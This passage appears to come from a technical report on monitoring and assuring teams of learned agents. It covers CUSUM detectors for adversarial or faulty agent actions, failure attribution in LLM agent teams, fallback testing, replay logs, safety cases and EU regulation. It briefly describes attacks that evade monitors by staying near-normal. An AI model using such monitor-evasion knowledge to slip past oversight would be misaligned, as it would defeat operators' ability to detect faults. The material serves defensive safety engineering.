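Suppose a guard normally changes 5% of a policy's decisions each day, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and sensor wear raises the average to 6%. An alarm set at 8% would take about 44 days to go off, on average. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 percentage points would rise by about half a point a day and go off after about 10 days, on average. If daily readings are independent and normally distributed, each test would raise a false alarm about once every two years or less often.

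The test works only if the normal average stays constant. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, CUSUM on the raw readings had an average ranking score of 0.495, no better than guessing, since readings change a great deal during an ordinary landing. Prediction errors are more suitable. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a teammate's continuous commands, such as the forces on its joints, as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score becomes

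$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the predictions are accurate, the score averages −d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of values in the command. One CUSUM detects scores that are too low. A second detects scores that are too high, because an agent that follows the prediction too exactly is also behaving abnormally.

This detector identified the most damaging attacks in fewer than 5 steps with a very low false-alarm rate. Using CUSUM instead of a simple moving average raised the ranking score from 0.68 to 0.995 when one of five walking robots moved at random.

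Kazari and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that attacks can escape detection only if they have very little effect. In one pursuit game, random actions by a single agent cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about a fifth, but the ranking score was only 0.68. All of these results come from simulated attacks, so the detection rate for ordinary faults in real equipment could be quite different.

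### False alarms across a team

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one agent can be unmanageable for a team. If each of 67 agents has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one somewhere is

$$1-0.99^{67}\approx 49\%.$$

Operators would therefore see a false alarm about every second day. If real faults occur once in 100 days and the monitor catches 95% of them, only about one in 50 days with an alarm would involve a detected fault, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Cutting the team's rate to one false alarm in 100 days would require a daily rate of about 0.015% per agent, and such a strict threshold would delay the detection of real faults.

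Operators can also require observers to agree before acting on an alarm. If two neighbours watch each agent and each has a 1% daily false-alarm rate, acting on either alarm would mean a false alarm on 74% of days. Requiring both alarms would reduce this to 0.7%. But if each neighbour notices a real fault 90% of the time, both notice it only 81% of the time. These figures hold only if the neighbours make mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a rainstorm or if both use copies of the same prediction network.

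An alarm score measures how unusual something is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A robot may steer safely round a yellow box even if it has never seen one before, whereas the hidden attacker in the foraging task behaved almost normally and did great damage. To judge how serious a fault is, operators need to consider how soon it could hurt someone, whether the damage would be reversible and whether other agents are likely to copy or amplify it.

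Operators also need to consider the harm a response can cause. If only one alarm in 50 is real, an automatic response does more good than harm on average only if it prevents more than 50 times as much harm in a real failure as it causes each time it is triggered. Slowing the robots down may meet that condition when shutting down the warehouse would not. Operators can slow the robots first while they check a second source of evidence.

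### Why blame is hard to trace

Counterfactual replay looks for the cause of a failure by changing one action and running events again:

1. Engineers restore a simulator to the moment before a suspect action.
2. They replace that action with a better one and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. They let all the agents respond to the new situation.
4. They repeat the run with different random events and compare how often the failure occurs.

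Replay gives a clear answer when one mistake causes the failure, but actions often interact. Suppose two robots enter a narrow aisle and collide. Either could have prevented the collision by waiting, so replay identifies both as causes. The most useful correction may be a rule, shared by both robots, about which goes first. Now suppose two robots are parked in front of an emergency exit and each alone would block it. Moving one leaves the exit blocked, so replay identifies neither as a cause.

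The Shapley value, which can divide credit for a team's success, can also divide responsibility for a failure. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the agents in group S act as they did and all the others follow a safe default. Agent i's share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where N is the full set of n agents. As with credit, the share is an average over every order of joining. Each robot receives half of the responsibility in both the aisle and the exit examples.

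With 67 agents, the exact calculation would need results for about 10²⁰ groups, so engineers would have to sample random orders. The shares also depend on the chosen default. They measure influence rather than fault, so one of the robots in the aisle would still receive half even if it had right of way.

### How well automated attribution works

When a team of language models fails, most of the evidence is text, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause. They usually report two measures, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Step accuracy is how often a method finds the exact step that caused the failure, and agent accuracy is how often it finds the agent responsible. An agent may act many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

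*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on what each agent did with the information it received. In one failed run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are furthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. BLADE estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. A model uses these findings and the full record to choose the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

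*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 much longer failed runs, averaging 156 recorded steps. The average is 22 in an earlier benchmark, Who&When, and 7.5 in its larger successor, Who&When Pro. The first five rows below give BLADE's results. The last row gives the best result from six methods in *LongRCA Bench*, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Test set | Origin of failures | Exact step | Responsible agent |
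|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | Natural | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Natural | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 24.1% | 51.1% |

The 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often responsible in each source of tasks. An engineer who also read the five steps on either side of the suggested one would find the cause in 37.4% of cases. More capable models may do better, but at this accuracy the output is a place to start looking and should not be used to decide which agent to retrain or remove.

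Injected failures have more reliable labels. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases where the error made the run fail. Injected errors may also be easier to find, but the test sets also differ in length and design, so the table does not isolate this effect. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, a record of the original instructions revealed which step had been altered, and Guo and colleagues had to remove it before testing.

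People often disagree about what caused a natural failure. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and the same role 66.1% of the time. In 38.1% of comparisons, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several answers can be reasonable when agents depend on each other. Low accuracy in attributing failures therefore reflects both weak methods and cases with no single correct answer.

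*AgenTracer* uses counterfactual replay to label failures automatically, then trains a small model on the labelled failures. Engineers could also use replay to check the step that an attribution method identifies. If correcting that step doesn't prevent the failure, they need to look for another cause. Developers of traffic or grid controllers could use replay directly, since their agents exchange numbers and leave no written reasoning to interpret.

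### Testing the fallback

If operators respond to a failure by switching off the faulty agent, its teammates may react badly because they learned to work with it. Suppose a line of highway signs shows 60, 50, 40 and 30 miles per hour as drivers approach a queue, and each agent takes account of the limit at the next sign. If the 40 sign fails and reverts to a default of 70, the agent before it may raise its own limit, and drivers could reach the queue with almost no warning. Keeping the failed sign at 40 would preserve the sequence for the moment, but the limit would be wrong once the queue had cleared.

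Removing an agent can also overload the others. For example, five batteries might each be absorbing 4 kilowatts of surplus solar power, with a maximum of 5 kilowatts each. If a false alarm removes one, the other four can still absorb the surplus, but only by running at full capacity. If one of those four then has a real fault, the remaining three can't absorb it all.

Testers should therefore switch off each agent in turn while the others keep running, at busy and quiet times and in the middle of a task. They should also test pairs of agents failing together (a team of 67 has 2,211 pairs) and the whole team failing at once. For each case, they should compare possible fallbacks, such as holding the last action, using a simple rule-based controller or stopping everything, though stopping is not always safe.

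The return to learned control also needs testing. A policy with memory may resume with an outdated history, and its teammates may have moved into unfamiliar positions. The system can also switch back and forth if the fallback clears the alarm and the learned policy immediately triggers it again. Requiring a longer period of normal readings before the policy returns would reduce this risk.

If the fallback depends on a person, the test should include the time that person needs to understand the situation and take over. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends channels for alerts, approval and takeover with clearly assigned roles, as well as rollback, which undoes an agent's actions. Rollback can reverse a change to a code repository, but not a collision or a completed payment.

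### Records that allow replay

Engineers can investigate only what the system recorded. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls the quality of these observations a critical prerequisite for attribution. To replay an incident, they need:

- the exact version and settings of every policy, guard and detector, including the prompts of language models;
- each agent's observations as it received them, with missing values marked, and the contents of its memory;
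- every message, with the sender, the recipient and the times of sending and arrival;
- the action the policy chose, any change the guard made and what the equipment actually did;
- random seeds, or the sampled outputs themselves, and all results from outside tools;
- alarms, human interventions and independent measurements of the surroundings, including harm to outsiders.

All the clocks must agree, or a late message may appear to have arrived before the decision it should have influenced. The record must also begin well before the alarm. In *LongRCA Bench*, half of the errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run, and 28% occurred more than 100 steps before it. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle for simple controllers. If 67 agents decide every 30 seconds and each decision takes a kilobyte to record, a day's record is about 190 megabytes.

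Qi and colleagues recommend making logs tamper-evident and removing personal information from them where the law or privacy requires it. Redaction can interfere with replay, because a language model may respond differently to a redacted message. Keeping a secure, unredacted original with restricted access would avoid this problem where the rules permit it.

Engineers can check a record by feeding the logged observations back to the same policies with the same memory and random seeds. If the policies produce different actions, the record is missing something. Counterfactual replay, in which an engineer changes an action to see what would have happened, requires a record that passes this check. It also requires a simulator to supply the responses of the other agents and the surroundings, which would have differed from those in the log. A conclusion about what would have prevented an accident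 therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulator as well as the record.

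## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A simulator score, a proof about a guard and a month of operation without incident each cover part of the risk, and someone has to decide whether together they justify letting the team of agents run. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power support such decisions with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

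For the brakes of a single warehouse robot, a safety case might consist of:

- a claim, which must be either true or false: the robot stops within 1 metre of detecting a person;
- the operating conditions: a dry floor, a speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a load of up to 50 kilograms;
- evidence: 300 braking tests in which the robot always stopped in time;
- an argument that connects the evidence to the claim: the tests used the top speed, the heaviest load and worn brakes, so ordinary stops should be easier;
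- known doubts: nobody has tested the robot on a slope.

A safety case needs an argument that explains how the evidence supports the claim. For example, 300 tests with an empty robot would support a much weaker claim than 300 tests with a loaded one. The argument is easy to leave out because the evidence can seem sufficient by itself.

### A claim that could turn out false

To be testable, a safety claim must state in advance which software it covers, where and with whom the system will work, which harm counts and how often that harm may occur. No test could refute "the system is safe", because it specifies no harm, rate or conditions. If a robot bruises someone's ankle, the developer can reply that a bruise is minor, or that nobody should have used the robot on a wet floor.

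A requirement with a numerical limit can still be impractical to test. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for assuring robot swarms, using robots that store coats at public events as an example. One requirement allows fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults, which operators can check from a log. Another allows such collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. At one collision a day, detecting a change that small would take more than 20,000 years of operation with the fault and as long without it. If the limit were instead a doubling of collisions, operators could test it within weeks.

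### AMLAS-RL and its simulated vehicle

Hawkins and colleagues designed their method, AMLAS, for models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (July 2025) and called the result AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones.

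| Stage | What it must produce | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, collide in at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build and test | Unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
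| 3. Data management | Data requirements and plans for training, internal testing and verification | Random layouts, with extra verification tests near the obstacle |
| 4. Model learning | A trained policy, a development log and internal test results | A policy that passed the developers' tests |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Poor results near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

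Each stage also adds part of the argument, and a failure can send developers back to an earlier stage. The third stage differs most from the original method. A model that learns from labelled examples has a dataset that reviewers can inspect, but a reinforcement learner generates its data by acting. Reviewers therefore examine the plans and check whether the simulator is accurate and covers the intended conditions. Developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to it.

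| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000, to build the model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The tests near the obstacle revealed a weakness that had not shown up with random starts, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. But they accept the other results too readily. With 500 trials, the 95% interval around 60.8% runs from about 56% to 65%, so the vehicle may well miss the 60% requirement. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the results give an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 15.5.

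The printed formulas also contain errors. One requires a collision in at least 60% of missions because the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The results suggest that the software was correct, but reviewers of a safety case should check that each formula matches the requirement it stands for.

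### What a team adds

AMLAS-RL treats the learned component as a single agent in an environment. For a team, the operating conditions must also list the partners and their software versions, and someone must test how the agents interact. Evidence about each agent alone is not enough. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that safe agents can form an unsafe system, by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together.

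A warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose one vendor's robots stop whenever another robot is within 2 metres, while the other vendor's robots wait for nearby traffic to move before they leave an emergency exit. Each fleet keeps the exit clear when it works alone, but if one robot of each kind meets there, both wait and the exit stays blocked. Each vendor's safety case would miss this, even if it were sound. An assessor can test both fleets together as one larger agent, or verify promises between the vendors, like the contracts used with action masks, but both vendors would have to cooperate in either case.

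Abeywickrama and colleagues set separate requirements for a whole swarm in normal operation, partial failure and the worst acceptable case. However, they leave learning by individual robots to AMLAS, and they checked their requirements in a simulated space of 4 by 4 metres. AMLAS-RL covers learning but not teams, so neither it nor their process covers a team that learns on its own.

Updates by other owners can also make a safety case out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an application built on another company's model may change without its owner's control, so the owner cannot assume that the version it assessed is the one in use. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government on language-model agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three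 levels of control: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents interact in an open environment with no central authority. A warehouse that buys robots from two vendors is probably at the second level if the vendors control the updates, even though one company owns the building.

### A warehouse with two vendors

Consider a hypothetical warehouse with 25 robots from vendor A and 15 from vendor B, which together make 10,000 trips a day. The operator's top claim could read:

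> With vendor A's software 3.1 and vendor B's software 2.4, a robot will hit a person at more than 0.25 metres per second no more than once in 10 million trips. This applies on a dry floor with up to 12 trained staff, message delays of up to 200 milliseconds and at most two broken-down robots.

By the 3/n rule, supporting this claim directly would take 30 million trips without such a collision, or more than eight years. The operator can instead separately estimate how often a robot would hit someone unless its safety guard braked (a dangerous approach) and how often the guard fails in those cases. If dangerous approaches occur at most once in 1,000 trips and the guard fails in at most one in 10,000 of them, collisions occur at most once in 10 million trips. Testers could support the guard's failure rate with 30,000 staged approaches to a dummy without a failure, which would take 500 hours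 at one a minute.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard works as well in real dangerous approaches as in staged ones. If most real approaches happen because dust has covered a rangefinder that the guard also uses, the guard will fail far more often than it did in the staged ones. The uncertainty in the two limits also adds up, so if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

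| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard fails to stop a robot at most once in 10,000 dangerous approaches | Staged approaches with both vendors' robots, heavy loads, worn brakes and dirty sensors | Any failure to stop in the 30,000 trials, or a false reading that misleads both policy and guard |
| The mixed fleet makes at most one dangerous approach per 1,000 trips | Simulation and trials on a closed floor with every pairing of software versions | A pairing or traffic level that exceeds the limit |
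| Failures leave people safe and exits clear | Trials that disable each robot, pairs of robots, the radio and each vendor's whole fleet | A blocked exit, or a robot that keeps moving after it loses contact |
| Staff can detect a fault and stop both fleets | Planted faults at busy and quiet times, and unannounced drills | A planted fault that nobody notices in time, or a stop button that halts only one fleet |
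| The robots run the software that was tested | Automatic version checks and vendors' update records | An update the operator did not approve |

Engineers can check the evidence for the second sub-claim by comparing results from different methods. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues combine formal models with simple and detailed simulations in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. If a simple model predicts few dangerous approaches and a detailed one predicts many, engineers can investigate why they differ. Agreement is less informative if both models use the same wrong braking distance.

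The operator should also record the doubts that remain. For example, a dummy does not step backwards without warning, the staff in the trials knew they were taking part, and nobody tested three robots failing together. Managers who know about these doubts can accept the risk, pay for more tests or narrow the operating conditions.

### How much evidence to demand

A rate of one in 10 million is a suitable limit for injuries, but would be too strict for parcels that go to the wrong bay. One such error in 1,000 trips might be acceptable, and 3,000 trips without one would support that claim in less than a day.

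How much evidence the operator needs before deployment also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Staff can clear a blocked aisle within minutes, so the operator can reasonably start with modest evidence and rely on quick detection. Because a crushed hand may never recover, the evidence on injuries must come from tests that put nobody at risk, before the robots work near people.

If the software is frozen, the operator can add up evidence over time. If it is updated weekly and no argument connects one version to the next, the count restarts each week, after 70,000 trips, so failure-free operation could never support a limit lower than about one failure in 23,000 trips. If the policies learn continuously, past tests provide little evidence about the policy in use, and the safety case has to rest on the guard and on limits to what learning can change. Batching the updates and testing each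 batch before release would avoid much of this difficulty.

### A staged release

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) notes that the right methods and measures depend on how mature a system is. A staged release follows this principle, because each stage exposes people to a little more risk and yields evidence that the previous stage could not.

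| Stage | Who controls the robots | What it can reveal | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The existing controller | Software crashes, missing data, commands the guard would block | Two weeks without an unexplained unsafe command |
| Advice only | A dispatcher, who sees the policy's suggestions | Poor routes in live traffic, and whether people catch them | Staff catch every planted unsafe route |
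| Limited area | The learned policies, with three robots from each vendor | Physical interactions between the fleets | 15,000 trips with no guard failure and few enough dangerous approaches |
| Full use | The learned policies, with all 40 robots | Congestion and rare combinations of faults | Continuous review |

Like the open-loop testing in Nashville, shadow running cannot show where the new policy's own choices would lead. In the advice stage, a dispatcher who has approved hundreds of good routes may stop checking them, so testers should deliberately include some bad ones. The example requirements of Abeywickrama and colleagues assign 5 to 20 robots to each trained supervisor, so a fleet of 40 would need at least two supervisors.

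The limited area must include both vendors' robots to produce evidence about how they interact. Even then, six robots form only 15 pairs, compared with 780 among 40 robots, so serious congestion may not appear until the last stage. The operator could reduce that risk by adding a few robots at a time. The 15,000 trips would support only a claim that fewer than one trip in 5,000 fails, which is far too weak for injuries, so the injury claim still depends on the guard tests.

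The operator should write down the criteria for stopping before the release begins, when nobody is under pressure to keep going. In this warehouse they could include:

- a robot touches a person, or a guard fails to brake;
- dangerous approaches exceed one per 1,000 trips over a week;
- a robot runs software that the safety case does not cover;
- staff lose the ability to stop either fleet.

After a stop, the fleet should go back at least one stage until engineers have found the cause and corrected the safety case.

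Engineers can use the argument to identify what to retest after an update. If vendor A replaces software 3.1 with 3.2, they can first feed recorded observations to both versions to see where their choices differ. They then need to test 3.2 with itself, with vendor B's 2.4 and, if the robots will not all update at once, with 3.1. They also have to measure dangerous approaches again. The staged braking tests remain valid if the brakes, sensors and guard are unchanged, unless the new policy brings robots towards people in ways those tests did not cover.

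None of this is possible if vendor A can update its robots without notice. The operator's contracts should therefore include the right to delay an update and to restore the previous version. Urgent security fixes are harder to handle, because delaying them leaves a known weakness in place. The safety case could plan for them, for instance by restricting the updated robots to low speed in an area without people until testing is complete.

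### What standards and laws require

Existing standards deal mostly with single machines or single learned components. Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed several in 2023, including UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, and found that none was aimed at robot swarms. The international standards for industrial and service robots also covered individual robots, not group behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, a more recent specification, concerns AI inside road vehicles, so it would not apply to a warehouse.

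European machinery law comes closest to addressing the problem. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026, consolidated text) requires manufacturers to assess the risks from interactions between machines that are arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole. If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls on one must also be able to stop the others where their continued operation could be dangerous. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, and an autonomous mobile machine must not operate if its remote supervision function is inactive.

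For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must also consider hazards from the way that behaviour is intended to develop. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and the machine must store data on safety-related software decisions for a year. The regulation doesn't define the term, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether these duties cover a policy that was trained and then frozen, like most deployed policies.

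This leaves two possible gaps for the warehouse. The first is that two fleets bought separately may not count as an integral whole if they only share a floor, although their robots can block one another. The second is that independent assessment may not be compulsory. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists self-evolving safety components among the products that need it, but a learned route planner behind a fixed guard might not count as such a component.

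In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components.

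The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which affects whether a learned policy counts as high-risk. According to the amendment's preamble, a system intended only to optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function. A vendor could therefore argue that its route planner only saves time. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, so the planner could still qualify if a bad route can lead to a collision. The new definition and dates do not settle how to assess several learned policies together when each is acceptable alone.

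### Discipline or paperwork

Supporters value safety cases for making people state their assumptions. Lee and colleagues call them an epistemic discipline, meaning that explicit claims, evidence and baselines keep judgements about uncertain risks consistent and open to review. In the warehouse, anyone who multiplies the two failure rates has to explain why the guard would not fail in the same conditions that cause dangerous approaches. If a report listed the test results separately, readers could miss that assumption.

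Critics reply that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and choose the claim, the conditions and the evidence themselves. They can narrow the claim until the system passes or set a lenient threshold. Imrie and colleagues fixed their 60% requirement before training and attribute it to domain knowledge, but do not explain why it is acceptable for a delivery vehicle to fail four times in ten. A safety case could prove that such a vehicle meets its requirements without giving a good reason to use it.

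In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

An operator without a safety case would still rely on the same assumptions, so the criticism is a reason to change who controls the case. A separate team could try to refute each sub-claim, with access to both vendors' software and the authority to delay the release. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry that keeps every approved version of a case, so a regulator could see whether a threshold changed after disappointing tests. The regulator could also ask the operator which releases its safety cases have delayed or changed. If there are none after many releases,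 the cases are probably written to justify decisions managers have already made.
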